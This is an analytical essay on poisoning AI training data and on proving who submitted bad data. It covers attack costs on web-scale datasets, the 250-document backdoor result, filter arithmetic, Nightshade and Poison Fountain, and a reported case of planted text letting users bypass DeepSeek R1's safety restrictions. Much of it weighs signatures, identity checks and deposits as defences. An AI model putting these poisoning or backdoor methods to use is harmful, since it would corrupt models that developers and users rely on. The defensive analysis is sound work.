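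For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The same sum would have bought the same share of COYO-700M, another large dataset. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of the images in any of the ten datasets, and 0.79% in the most exposed. Older datasets were generally easier to poison because more of their domains had expired. Some earlier attacks had needed only 0.01% of the data, but at least one assumed the attacker could also rewrite the captions, which buying a domain does not allow.

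An attacker using frontrunning, the Wikipedia method, would need to control a page for only a few minutes, because they could predict to the minute when the copying program would reach it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2023 paper that an attacker could have altered up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, which is far more text than 250 documents.

Some of these weaknesses have since become harder to exploit. Carlini and colleagues persuaded the maintainers of six of the ten datasets to adopt hash checks, and supplied code that added the checks to the most popular download program. They also notified Wikipedia, and proposed taking snapshots of articles in random order or holding back recent edits until trusted moderators have had time to reverse malicious ones. Hashes don't help with a new crawl, though a public log of a dataset's contents would at least let outsiders see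 what a trainer had collected.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report one from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that later became part of the training data for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. The text allowed users to bypass the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne cite an account that Pliny co-wrote, so their evidence comes at least partly from someone claiming credit for the attack. Someone who preferred to deny it could have said that he published the text for other people to read and never sent it to DeepSeek.

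Hu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues, which found that planted content can get through realistic systems for collecting web data. But an outsider cannot be sure that a particular document will reach the training set, because a crawler may miss it, a filter may remove it, or the trainer may choose other material.

### How much a filter helps

Trainers already filter web text for quality, so an obvious reply to the 250-document study is to filter for poison as well. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how well this would work for a model with 5 trillion parameters, similar to public estimates of the size of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Their filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text:

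- Poison that must reach the model: 250 documents × 1,150 tokens = 287,500 tokens.
- Poison the attacker must supply, if one token in 1,000 gets through: 287,500 × 1,000 = about 287 million tokens.
- Size of the training set: 5 trillion parameters × 20 tokens = 100 trillion tokens.
- Attacker's share of the training set: 287 million ÷ 100 trillion = 0.00029%.

With a filter that catches 99%, the attacker needs only 29 million tokens.

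The size of the training set affects only the last line. The attacker would need the same 287 million tokens if the set were ten times smaller, because the calculation assumes that 250 documents are enough for any model. Souly and colleagues demonstrated this only up to 13 billion parameters, and the hypothetical model is almost 400 times larger. Their 250-document figure is also for a backdoor that produces gibberish. If a malicious command takes ten or a hundred times as many documents, the attacker's total rises by the same factor.

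The document length matters less. Banerjee and Aarne use 1,150 tokens per document, but Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680. The attacker has to plant 250,000 documents at either length, and at the longer one they would total 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the training set.

The result is more encouraging for the trainer when stated as a number of documents. One person could write 250 web pages, but 250,000 would take automation and many websites or accounts. Those pages would also have to share a trigger, which would then no longer be very rare, even if it appeared nowhere else. A trainer who counted unusual strings or looked for large groups of similar pages would have a much better chance of noticing the attack.

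The weakest assumption is probably that each poisoned document has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through. Filters detect particular features, and documents that serve the same purpose tend to share them. A filter might therefore remove all 250,000 or pass nearly all of them. An attacker who could find out in advance what passes the filter would again need about 250. In an extreme example from Draganov and colleagues, poisoned data remained effective after every filter they tried, including one that used a full description of the attack.

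Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never removes honest text, and acknowledge that a real one would. If it wrongly flagged one honest token in every thousand, it would discard 100 billion tokens of honest text along with the 287 million tokens of poison, and only about one flagged token in 350 would be poisoned. A trainer might accept losing 0.1% of its data, but a platform that accused every uploader whose text was flagged would almost always be accusing an innocent person. It would need other evidence to support an accusation, such as a trace from the model's bad output back to particular records.

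### Poisoning as protest

Some people plant bad data openly because they object to how AI companies obtain training material or to the technology itself. In 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a program for artists who do not want companies to train image generators on their work without permission. It makes changes to a picture that people hardly notice but that cause a model to associate the picture with something else. A model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs might draw cats when a user asks for a dog. In the developers' own tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt what an image generator produced for a particular word. These tests show that the method can work, but not that it has damaged a commercial model.

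Artists can make a reasonable case for Nightshade. It affects only those who train on the altered pictures, so a company that asks permission and respects a refusal has little to fear. The program is meant to make unauthorised copying costly enough that paying for a licence becomes the better choice. But the altered pictures can also reach people who did nothing to provoke the protest. A university researcher or a volunteer project might collect them, and would have less money than a company to spend on finding and removing them.

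Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, has a broader aim: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to its website, as quoted by Futurism. The organisers regard these systems as a threat to humanity. They ask website owners to place hidden links on their pages, and crawlers that follow the links receive a practically endless supply of poisoned computer code with logic errors and other bugs. An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major American AI companies.

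The Register also reported, as quoted in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, that the 250-document study inspired the project. The study supports the project less than this suggests, because Souly and colleagues planted a response to a rare trigger, and their models wrote normally without it. Poison Fountain supplies faulty code without a trigger, apparently to make models worse at programming in general. All the working code in the training set counteracts the faulty code, so a few hundred documents would probably achieve very little.

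Futurism reports no evidence that Poison Fountain has harmed a model. It also questions how many website owners will take part and whether companies will filter the data out. If every faulty program comes from the same source, a trainer that identifies the source can exclude them all at once.

The project's defenders argue that regulation alone cannot stop a technology already available worldwide, so sabotage is one of the few options left. Even a small amount of poison might force companies to spend more on checking the data they collect, or to buy data from people willing to vouch for it. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Poison Fountain* countered that many recent improvements in AI came from reinforcement learning and better ways of running models, neither of which depends on crawled text. This objection seems stronger against Poison Fountain than against a backdoor. Reinforcement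 learning can reward code that passes tests, which should correct a general habit of writing bugs, but it did not remove the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents, presumably because the trigger never came up during that stage. A model that writes faulty code is also most likely to harm its users, who had no say in how the developer collected its data.

The public statement would make it hard for Poison Fountain's organisers to claim they published the faulty code by mistake. A website owner who added one of the links has a better excuse. He could say he only wanted to keep crawlers away from his own pages, or that he never looked at what the link delivered. The crawler's record of an address and a time would fit either excuse as well as it would fit deliberate sabotage.

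## What repudiation means and what an uploader can deny

The website owner who says he only wanted to keep crawlers away admits adding the link and disputes only why he did it. An uploader who denies the act itself raises a different question, which requires different evidence.

### Repudiation in the STRIDE model

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, asked Microsoft's product teams to check every design for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. At the skin-lesion company, they might look like this:

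| Threat | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger logs in as the holder of account 1187 |
| Tampering | Integrity | An employee changes a label in the database |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The account-holder denies sending a photograph, and nobody can show otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider downloads patients' photographs |
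| Denial of service | Availability | Someone floods the website so that nobody can upload |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary uploader gains the power to edit other people's labels |

An uploader can poison the data without carrying out any of the other five threats. The holder of account 1187 has permission to submit photographs, so he can submit a false label without stealing an identity or making an unauthorised change. But he can blame spoofing or tampering, by claiming that a stranger used the account or an employee altered the label. Kohnfelder and Garg likewise listed spoofing, tampering with security logs and gaps in logging as ways for a person to avoid being traced.

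Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) defines repudiation as claiming not to have performed an action, such as sending an email. Microsoft's *The STRIDE Threat Model* (2005) adds the condition that other people cannot prove otherwise. By that definition, the weakness lies in the system's records as much as in the person's honesty. A 2014 textbook by the security engineer Adam Shostack, quoted in Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE* handout, also includes people who say they were not responsible. This covers an uploader who admits sending a bad record but calls it a mistake.

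Shostack's training course *Threat Modeling* (2020) gives the example of identity-theft victims who truthfully deny charges that a criminal ran up. A bank that could defeat every denial would make those victims pay. A good system therefore has to help true denials succeed as well as make false ones fail. If the skin-lesion company kept login records, deleting them could hurt the account-holder more than the company, because they might show that the thirty mislabelled melanomas came from a device he had never used before.

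### A denied action in Husky AI

The *Machine Learning Attack Series* on the blog Embrace the Red describes a case of repudiation involving Husky AI, a small demonstration system that recognises pictures of huskies. An attacker called Mallory replaces the model file with a backdoored version and then denies doing so. Mallory alters a finished model rather than submitting training data, but an investigator faces much the same problem.

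The blog's author set a Linux auditing program to watch the model file, then copied the file to test the log. The entry contained the time, the command and the account name, "ubuntu". Microsoft's *Repudiation* suggests asking of such systems, "Can I tie every action to an identity?" This entry ties the action only to an account. "Ubuntu" is a common default account name on rented servers, and several people may share it. The entry also contained a session number, and the author suggests comparing such entries with login times, which might narrow the list of suspects.

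The log has other limits. The author copied the model instead of replacing it, so the test did not reproduce Mallory's attack. An entry for a replacement would show that someone had written to the file, but not what the new model did. An investigator would need the old and new files, or at least their hashes, to show that the contents had changed. An intruder might also edit the log, so the author recommends sending entries quickly to a separate machine.

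### Evidence of origin, submission and receipt

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* describes non-repudiation as a guarantee that users can't do something and later deny it. No system can literally guarantee that, since anyone can deny anything. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation* (2020), an international standard, describes a more modest service that creates, keeps and checks evidence about whether an event happened, so that people can resolve a dispute about it. The standard does not cover arbitration, and it makes non-repudiation depend on a clear security policy and the surrounding law.

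Santiago and Vigneron (2005), in *Study for Automatically Analysing Non-repudiation*, define several kinds of evidence by who creates it and who keeps it. Three of them matter most to an uploader:

- **Origin:** the uploader signs the record, and the platform keeps the signature as evidence that he sent it.
- **Submission:** a delivery agent signs a statement that the uploader handed over the record, and the uploader keeps the statement.
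- **Receipt:** the platform signs a statement that it received the record, and the uploader keeps it.

The person who might later deny an event creates the evidence of it, and the person the denial would harm keeps that evidence. Evidence of submission is useful when a record passes through an intermediary. For example, an annotator with a signed statement from a labelling contractor could prove that he gave the contractor his labels, but not that the trainer received them.

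The evidence also has to show what was submitted. Zhou and Gollmann point out in *Certified Electronic Mail* that a post office's certificate of posting shows that someone posted an envelope, but not what was in it. In their electronic version, the delivery agent signs the message itself. If the skin-lesion website only displayed "300 files received", the account-holder could not use that to prove which labels he had chosen.

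### From a valid signature to a person

Suppose the company had required signatures and wanted to use one against the holder of account 1187. Its argument would run as follows:

1. The signature on this photograph and label matches the public key registered to account 1187.
2. The key belonged to the account-holder.
3. Nobody else could use the matching private key.
4. His device showed him the photograph and label that it signed.
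5. Therefore, he knowingly signed this record and sent it.

Anyone can check the first premise by running a program. The second premise depends on how the company registered the key. If it accepted whatever key a new user's browser supplied, the signatures would show that one key signed all 300 photographs, but not whose key it was. A certificate from an authority that had checked his passport would be better evidence of his identity.

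The third premise fails if someone steals or borrows the key. McCullagh and Caelli (2000), in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, describe how a malicious program could find a private key on a computer, send it to a thief and erase itself. The owner might then be unable to prove the theft, and the company might be unable to rule it out.

Santiago and Vigneron used software to search for attacks on a non-repudiation protocol and found none that defeated its evidence. When they gave the simulated attacker one participant's private key, the attacker could create evidence of origin in that participant's name. An uploader who planned to deny everything could leak his own key to create an excuse. A trusted time-stamp would help the company here if it showed that the signature existed before the leak, because the leak could not then explain the signature.

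The fourth premise concerns the signing software. Someone signing paper can see what he is signing, but someone signing digitally relies on a computer to sign the file he chose. Malware could display the label "melanoma" while signing "mole". McCullagh and Caelli want people to sign on independently evaluated systems, which they compare to the separate PIN pad that protects a card payment from an untrustworthy cash register. But few volunteers would buy special equipment to label photographs, and a trustworthy screen would not help much if the account-holder approved all 300 labels with one click.

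Even if all four premises are true, a signature proves only that someone signed the record, not that they sent it. A copied signature is as valid as the original, so an employee could submit one signed photograph fifty times. The protocol that Santiago and Vigneron studied also accepted repeated messages. They considered this harmless because both sides already had their evidence, but duplicates in a training set can give a mistake extra weight. The company could detect resubmitted records by having uploaders sign a unique submission number along with each picture and label.

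### Can the signer still object?

McCullagh and Caelli argue that engineers' use of "non-repudiation" conflicts with the law. A person can always dispute a handwritten signature by claiming that it was forged or obtained through fraud, undue influence or unconscionable conduct. Under the common-law rule they describe, the party relying on a disputed signature has to prove that it is genuine. The traditional safeguard is a witness who watches the person sign. Software checks a digital signature only after it has been made, and cannot establish who used the key.

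Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012) attributes the stronger claim, that a signer "will not be able to deny" signing, to some engineers and the marketing staff of e-signature vendors. Some designers added a "non-repudiation" bit to digital certificates, but McCullagh and Caelli doubt that one bit could establish this.

A legal system can, however, give a signature weight without making it conclusive. Article 13 of the United Nations' Model Law on Electronic Commerce allows a recipient to treat a message as coming from the supposed sender if the recipient properly applied a checking procedure that the sender had agreed to. The recipient loses that right after the supposed sender has warned that the message was not his and the recipient has had reasonable time to act. McCullagh and Caelli object that this leaves the supposed signer to prove a forgery. An uploader who discovered a theft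 only after the company had trained its model might also warn the company too late. Australia rejected Article 13's approach in 1999 and left the burden of proof with the party relying on the message.

Their objection is strong against a rule that makes an uploader prove a theft he may never have noticed, but weaker against using the signature as ordinary evidence. Even where the company has the burden of proof, 300 valid signatures made over several weeks would count heavily against an account-holder who offered no explanation, while one signature made the day after he reported a stolen laptop would not. Bella and Paulson leave similar room for judgement in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*. They used a theorem prover to verify what a protocol's evidence establishes, but acknowledged that their model might be too abstract and that a judge would have to take this into account.

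### Six denials from account 1187

Suppose the company accuses the account-holder of deliberately mislabelling thirty melanomas and causing the classifier to fail. He could answer in six ways.

An uploader can deny having sent the photographs. The company's upload records link the photographs to an account, and possibly to a household's internet connection, but they do not rule out a stolen password, a relative at the same computer or a stranger who rented the account. A signature would be better evidence, but only as reliable as the assumptions about the key and the device.

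An uploader might admit sending a photograph but deny sending the label now stored with it. He could insist that he labelled it "melanoma" and that an employee changed the label in the database. To refute him, the company needs his digital signature on the original picture and label, or a hash of both that its staff could not have altered since the upload. It should also keep the original file, since resizing the picture changes the hash.

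An uploader can deny that the company ever trained on the photograph. A receipt would prove only that the photograph arrived, since a filter may have rejected it or the company may have selected other pictures. To answer this denial, the company has to show which files it used to train the model in question, preferably with a list it finalized before the dispute began.

The account-holder could claim that the thirty photographs did no harm. The classifier might have missed these melanomas anyway, because the training set contained too few examples or because other uploaders made the same mistake. The most direct test is to retrain the classifier without the photographs and compare the results. Since training involves some randomness, the company should repeat the comparison several times. If the new classifiers missed the melanomas just as often, the account-holder would have a good defence.

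An uploader could claim that nothing is wrong with the record. To dispute this, the company would need the instructions he saw when he uploaded the photograph and reliable evidence of the diagnosis, such as a laboratory test on the tissue. If the form asked only for his opinion, a sincere wrong answer may have been acceptable. After a clean-label attack, the dispute would be about whether the rules forbade altering the pixels.

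The uploader could concede everything else and still claim he made an honest mistake. Signatures and logs don't record what he believed, so the company would have to rely on his conduct, such as whether he correctly identified the same kind of melanoma elsewhere, or on messages in which he discussed the plan.

Signatures and logs can help establish who sent the record, what it contained and whether the company used it. Deciding whether the record caused harm requires experiments, deciding whether it was acceptable requires medical expertise, and deciding what the uploader intended requires a judgement about their state of mind. The accusation succeeds only if all six denials fail. If the company is 90% sure that the first denial is false, and 90% sure that each later one is false given that the earlier ones are, it can be only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, sure of the whole accusation.

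The company doesn't always need to prove who sent the data or why. It can remove thirty wrongly labelled photographs from the next training set without knowing either.

### When the platform is dishonest

Suppose the account-holder noticed his mistake and sent thirty corrected labels a week later, but the company ignored them and now denies receiving them. A signed receipt would protect him, but the company could read the corrections and then decide not to issue one. Zhou and Gollmann call this the selective receipt problem.

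They also designed a protocol, which Bella and Paulson later verified, that makes the recipient sign before it can read the message. In this case, it would work as follows:

1. The uploader encrypts his corrections, signs the encrypted file and sends it to the company.
2. The company returns a signed receipt for the file, which it cannot yet read.
3. The uploader gives the decryption key to a third party that both sides trust.
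4. The third party signs the key and makes it available to both.

The uploader then has the company's receipt and the signed key, which together show that the company could read his corrections. The company has his signature and the same signed key, which show what he sent. Neither can get complete evidence by stopping early. The company can still refuse to sign at the second step, but the uploader then knows that he has no receipt and can complain at once.

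A dishonest platform could also frame an uploader by attaching his account number to someone else's bad photograph. Kohnfelder and Garg warned that software could do very little against a rogue administrator. A digital signature prevents this fraud if only the uploader has the private key, but not if the platform keeps a copy for his convenience. A message authentication code, a tag computed with a shared secret key, has the same weakness. The platform could create the tag itself, so an outsider could not tell which side had made it.

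### When a poisoner wants to prove authorship

An artist who uses Nightshade may want paying customers to know which pictures he has altered. In *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025) propose marking poisoned data so that authorised users can recognise it. In their example, a company publishes driving footage that it has altered to prevent models from learning from it. An approved research lab receives a secret key, uses it to detect the watermark, and then removes the poison with the company's software. People without permission don't receive the key, and the footage remains unusable to them as training data.

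The key is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value in a picture. The detector multiplies each pixel value by the matching number and adds the results. To watermark a picture, the poisoner slightly changes q of its d pixel values in the directions that raise this total. If each change has size ε, the total rises by about qε, which must exceed its natural variation between pictures. When a third party adds the watermark to a finished poisoned picture, q must be roughly proportional to √d/ε. When the poisoner reserves separate pixel values for the watermark, a q of about 1/ε² is enough, but fewer pixel values remain for the poison.

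Zhu and colleagues tested this on small photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. Without a watermark, one backdoor attack worked about 95% of the time. In the table, detection is the chance that a watermarked picture scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Watermarked values | Watermark added afterwards: detection / attack success | Separate values reserved: detection / attack success |
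|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.951 / 93% | 0.997 / 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.997 / 92% | 0.999 / 92% |
| 2,000 | 1.000 / 90% | 1.000 / 22% |
| 3,000 | 1.000 / 90% | 1.000 / 10% |

Reserving 3,000 values left only 72 for the poison, so the backdoor almost disappeared.

A watermark is weaker evidence of authorship than these detection rates suggest. A lab with the key could mark other pictures and blame the company. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest adding a message authentication code with a second key, which would stop a forger who had only the first. The company would need a digital signature to convince an outsider who trusted neither side. Even a genuine watermark identifies only who altered a picture, and someone else may have uploaded it. The holder of account 1187, for example, could have copied a marked photograph from another person's website.

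A saboteur who wanted to deny his work would leave out the watermark. Someone else might falsely claim credit for it. Each photograph has far more than thirty pixel values, so he could calculate a "key" that gave all thirty disputed photographs high scores, even though nobody had watermarked them. A claim of credit would be more credible if the claimant had published a hash of the key before the photographs reached the company.

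## Tying an account to a person or to a deposit

The holder of account 1187 could deny sending the data, and the company's upload records would link it only to his account. Companies that pay people to produce training data check identities more thoroughly than the skin-lesion website did, but their workers' accounts still pass from one person to another.

### The trade in data-work accounts

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, describes a black market in accounts on platforms that pay people to write and rate material for AI training. Many of the offers were for accounts on Outlier, which belongs to the data-labelling company Scale AI. New workers give these platforms their name, address, phone number, and identity and tax documents. The platforms base pay on typical wages in the worker's country, so a Spanish or American account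 earns far more for the same work than a Kenyan or Indian one.

Some workers try to buy an account from a richer country. Others work on someone else's account and split the pay with the owner. The reporters advertised under an invented Romanian name, offering workers 40% of an account's earnings, and talked to six people in Kenya. One said the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%.

In another test, a reporter posed as a resident of Spain, and a trader asked for his personal details to open an account in that name. The reporters stopped when Outlier required photo ID. If they had continued with a real resident's ID, a document check alone would have found nothing wrong, because the ID would have been genuine and its owner would have consented.

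The size of the market is uncertain. The trader claimed to open ten accounts a day, but he had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The reporters paid a seller $100 for an account and received nothing, so some of the trade is just swindling buyers. Briefly's *AI training is booming* mentions at least 100 Facebook groups that offered real and fake accounts.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier didn't answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting, and that it watches for suspicious behaviour, investigates flagged accounts and deactivates them when necessary. An identity check before the first task cannot establish who does later tasks. The monitoring does seem to catch some people, since one man who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier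 had blocked 40 of his accounts.

Not everyone who shares an account is a criminal. Relatives sometimes take turns using one, and some delivery riders lend theirs to undocumented friends for free. If the holder of account 1187 had lent it to a cousin, "I did not send it" would be true. The company might still penalise him for breaking a rule against sharing, but that is a much less serious accusation than sabotage. Someone might also have stolen the account. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, by Okta, which sells identity software, warns that criminals' use of stolen AI accounts makes their activity far harder to trace.

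### One person behind many accounts

The opposite problem is that one person can hold many accounts that look independent. Security engineers call this a Sybil attack. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that such attacks are practically impossible to prevent in a large network without a trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party.

His argument concerns computers whose only information about one another comes from messages. To check whether two identities are distinct, a computer can consult an authority, run its own test, or rely on reports from others. Without an authority, only the last two are available.

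A test has to set a task that one party could not do for two identities at once, such as solving a hard mathematical puzzle within a minute. But the weakest honest computer must also be able to pass, so an attacker with fifty times as much computing power as that computer can pass as fifty parties. All the identities must also be tested at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can finish one test and use the same machine for the next, creating as many identities as he likes. A website that admits members one at a time after a short quiz has the same weakness.

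Having existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If each newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, five colluding members can admit as many invented newcomers as they like. Even honest members can be fooled if they run their tests at different times, because the attacker can present a different identity to each group of five. With 2,000 honest members, one ordinary computer can obtain 2,000 ÷ 5 = 400 identities this way.

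Douceur notes that methods for identifying people generally involve some contact in the physical world, which the computers he considers lack. But a website that receives only forms and files is in nearly the same position.

This weakens any limit that a platform sets per account. If the skin-lesion company had allowed ten photographs per account, a saboteur could have sent the thirty mislabelled melanomas through three accounts. Where an email address is enough to register, he could have opened the extra accounts with almost no effort or expense. The limit might even have helped him, because thirty identical errors are suspicious in one account but look like different people's understandable mistakes when spread across thirty.

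*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that researchers most often propose certification by a trusted authority. It notes that Douceur gives no method for the authority to ensure that each party gets only one identity. Whoever issues the certificates must therefore find a way to do this.

### Documents, devices and proof of personhood

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reviews how an online service can check that there is a person behind an account. The service can ask for a selfie with a driving licence, or hold a video call. Both collect more information than it needs just to confirm that somebody is there. They are also becoming less reliable, because AI can generate convincing documents and faces that move on request, and fraudsters can buy photographs of real people holding up their passports.

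A key stored in a phone or a small security device is better evidence that the same device was present at each login. It weakens the excuse that someone stole the password, since the thief would have needed the device too. But it can't show who was holding the device, or that two devices belong to two people. Adler and colleagues conclude that phone numbers, email addresses and hardware keys are not scarce enough to tell people apart, because one person can acquire many of them.

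Their own proposal, the personhood credential, is meant to prove that someone is a real person without revealing which one. It would work as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a government, checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials. It might rely on a passport or a tax number.
2. The applicant stores the credential on her phone.
3. When she joins a website, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the website she holds a valid credential without disclosing the credential itself.
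4. The website knows her by a pseudonym that she uses nowhere else. The issuer and the websites cannot use the credential to connect her activity on different sites, even if they pool their records.

The website can then allow one account per credential. If it suspends her, she can't return with the same credential under a new name.

The limit of one credential per person would apply to each issuer separately, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single institution controls who may take part. If the skin-lesion company accepted five issuers, one person could open five accounts and might cast all five votes on a photograph. Accepting only one issuer would prevent this but would exclude everyone that issuer turned away.

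Lending is harder to prevent. The Canadian who takes half the wages is a real person and could pass a personhood check before handing over his account. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials should expire or that holders should regularly prove themselves again. That would make lending less convenient, but an owner who earns half the wages without working has good reason to repeat the check. The credentials would still make a large attack more difficult, because a saboteur who wanted thirty accounts would have to recruit or rob several other people, any of whom might report him.

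Personhood credentials can't be used to refute the claim "I did not send it", because they are designed to make the holder untraceable. The company could suspend the pseudonym behind account 1187 but could not use the credential to learn the holder's name. Adler and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap with AI agents. Someone harmed by an agent would have to identify its owner to sue, and the credential alone would not make that possible.

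### Anonymity and accountability

Some uploaders have good reasons to withhold their names. Adler and colleagues emphasise people living under authoritarian governments, and add that people will speak freely only if they believe they are anonymous. A strict document check also excludes people without official identification, who number about 850 million worldwide according to figures Adler and colleagues cite.

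Data workers may also need protection from the platform. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes someone who had earned roughly $20 to $30 comparing AI answers for Outlier. The company then emailed the worker, alleging a policy breach, and suspended the account. The worker says Outlier paid nothing and did not properly answer questions. Outlier did not answer the reporters' specific questions either, so it is unclear whether the suspension was justified. The worker had little recourse because the company both made the accusation and decided the outcome.

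Reliable identification would increase platforms' power over workers. If platforms shared the names of people they had suspended, one disputed decision could bar a worker from all similar jobs. Workers who feared this might not complain about unpaid wages or report that a project's instructions were producing bad labels.

Storing identity documents creates a further risk, because collecting more evidence of identity can make all of it less convincing if it leaks. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carries a report that Mercor, a startup that hires contractors to train AI, faced at least seven class-action lawsuits after a data breach that allegedly exposed recorded job interviews and facial biometric data. Workers can't change their faces after a leak the way they could change a password. If such files reached the account traders, a person accused of sabotage could plausibly claim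 that a stranger had used their documents to register.

However, anonymity protects saboteurs as well as honest workers. Patients whose melanomas the classifier missed cannot claim compensation from a saboteur known only by a pseudonym. Weak identity checks can also hurt innocent people, such as someone whose stolen documents a saboteur used to open an account.

Whether a platform should collect uploaders' legal names probably depends on what it needs them for. It needs a name to sue an uploader or report him to the police. A pseudonym backed by a personhood credential may be enough to limit his influence or stop him from returning after a suspension. A company that asks thousands of volunteers to label photographs would struggle to justify keeping copies of all their passports. It would have a better case for identifying a small paid team whose labels determine how a medical device behaves.

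### Deposits instead of names

A platform can also penalise an account without knowing who owns it. The uploader pays a deposit with each record and gets it back if the record proves sound. The platform can keep the deposit if it decides the record was bad, whether or not the account-holder sent it. This is harsh on a person whose account was used by a thief, because he loses the money for a record he didn't send.

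Harris and Waggoner (2019), in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, designed a deposit system for models that anybody can help to train. It runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. A program on the ledger, called a smart contract, holds the money and makes payments automatically. Because the program can't force anyone to pay a fine later, it takes the money in advance:

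1. The organiser publishes a model that already works reasonably well.
2. A contributor submits a record, its label and a deposit. The deposit is larger if someone else has updated the model recently, which makes a rapid burst of changes expensive.
3. The program adds the record to the model's training.
4. After a waiting period, perhaps a week, the contributor can request a refund. The program grants it if the current model gives the record the same label that the contributor did, and counts the record as verified.
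5. If the model disagrees, other contributors who have verified records of their own can claim shares of the deposit.

Each claimant's share of the deposit equals his share of all verified records, so someone who contributed 30 of 600 verified records can take 5%. This stops a saboteur from using a new account to recover his whole deposit. Dividing his verified records among ten accounts doesn't help him either, since the ten shares add up to the same total. But a saboteur whose other accounts had contributed 40% of all verified records could recover 40% of what he lost.

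Harris and Waggoner tested the system in a simulation where the model judged whether film reviews were positive. One contributor was honest and the other malicious. The malicious one was willing to spend about twice as much on deposits but submitted only a sixth as often. The model stayed accurate and the honest contributor made a profit.

*Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (Harris, 2020) describes a larger set of simulations, which tested three simple types of model on film reviews, news articles that might be fake, and fitness-tracker data from runners and cyclists. An honest and a malicious contributor each started with 10,000 units of money. The honest one made a profit and the malicious one lost money in all nine combinations of model and data, though in one of them the model's accuracy dropped sharply several times before recovering. Whenever the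 malicious contributor corrupted a model, he could claim part of the honest contributor's deposits, because the model's predictions then differed from the correct labels.

These results provide little evidence about targeted poisoning. The simulated attacker reversed every label, whereas the holder of account 1187 could have labelled 270 photographs correctly and only 30 falsely. The honest contributor also submitted far more often and checked the model's accuracy on a test set before deciding whether to contribute.

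A more basic problem is that the model is used to check its own training data. Suppose the published classifier already misclassified the rare melanoma as a mole. Its prediction would match the saboteur's false label, so he would get his deposit back, while a dermatologist who labelled the same melanoma correctly could lose hers. Harris and Waggoner expect other contributors to submit corrections during the waiting period, but that requires enough people who can recognise the melanoma.

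### Other ways to judge a record

Harris and Waggoner also describe a version in which a sponsor supplies a reward fund and test data. The sponsor publishes hashes of the test data at the start and reveals a randomly chosen tenth of it, so contributors can check whether the labels are honest. Each contributor stakes one unit of money. At the end, the program measures how much each contribution changed the model's error. A contributor who reduced it from 0.20 to 0.18 gains 0.02 units in the first round of payments, and the program repeats the calculation to distribute a larger fund.

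This removes the circular judgement but barely penalises a targeted attack. Missing every case of the rare melanoma would lower the classifier's accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the saboteur would lose at most one hundredth of his stake. He could then no longer stake a full unit, so the program would drop him from later rounds and he would lose nothing more.

*Enhancing Web Spam Detection through a Blockchain-Enabled Crowdsourcing Mechanism* (Kader, Kang and Seneviratne, 2024) describes a system with a much stiffer penalty. The system retrains a spam detector with the new records and measures its accuracy on the original dataset. The contributor gets the stake back with a proportional bonus if accuracy rises, but loses the entire stake if it falls at all. In a simulation with data on phishing websites, honest contributors' balances grew.

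But a saboteur could profit by submitting 270 useful photographs and 30 false ones if the model's overall accuracy rose. An honest contributor could lose the whole deposit by submitting an unfamiliar kind of case that made the model slightly worse on the old data. Kader and colleagues accept that well-intentioned users will sometimes lose their deposits, and say that preventing colluders from profiting needs further work.

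Some systems rely on other participants to judge contributions. *Leveraging Centric Data Federated Learning Using Blockchain For Integrity Assurance* (Ben Chaabene, Amayed and Cheriet, 2022) describes a design in which a reviewer pays a deposit, corrects bad records, and receives a refund and a reward. *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines voting among participants with rewards and confiscated stakes. *Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain* (2023) also requires a deposit from the auditors who check contributions, and an auditor who gives too many incorrect verdicts can lose all of it.

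Auditors with money at risk have a reason to be careful, but the system still has to determine which verdicts were wrong. If it follows the majority, a person with enough auditor accounts can approve his own bad records and have the honest auditors punished for objecting.

A good reputation can serve as a deposit too, because an uploader who spent months building one has something to lose. It deters him only if he can't easily replace it. AlgorithmWatch quotes an expert who says platform workers in South America commonly exchange accounts, and some sell a valuable one to pay off debts. A saboteur could therefore buy a reputation someone else had earned. He might also earn his own while attacking, as the malicious workers did in the experiments by Miao and colleagues.

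### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose an attack is worth 100 to a saboteur if nobody detects it and nothing if somebody does, and the platform catches one attack in four. If he forfeits a deposit of D when caught, his average profit is 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × D, so the attack is unprofitable only if the deposit exceeds 300.

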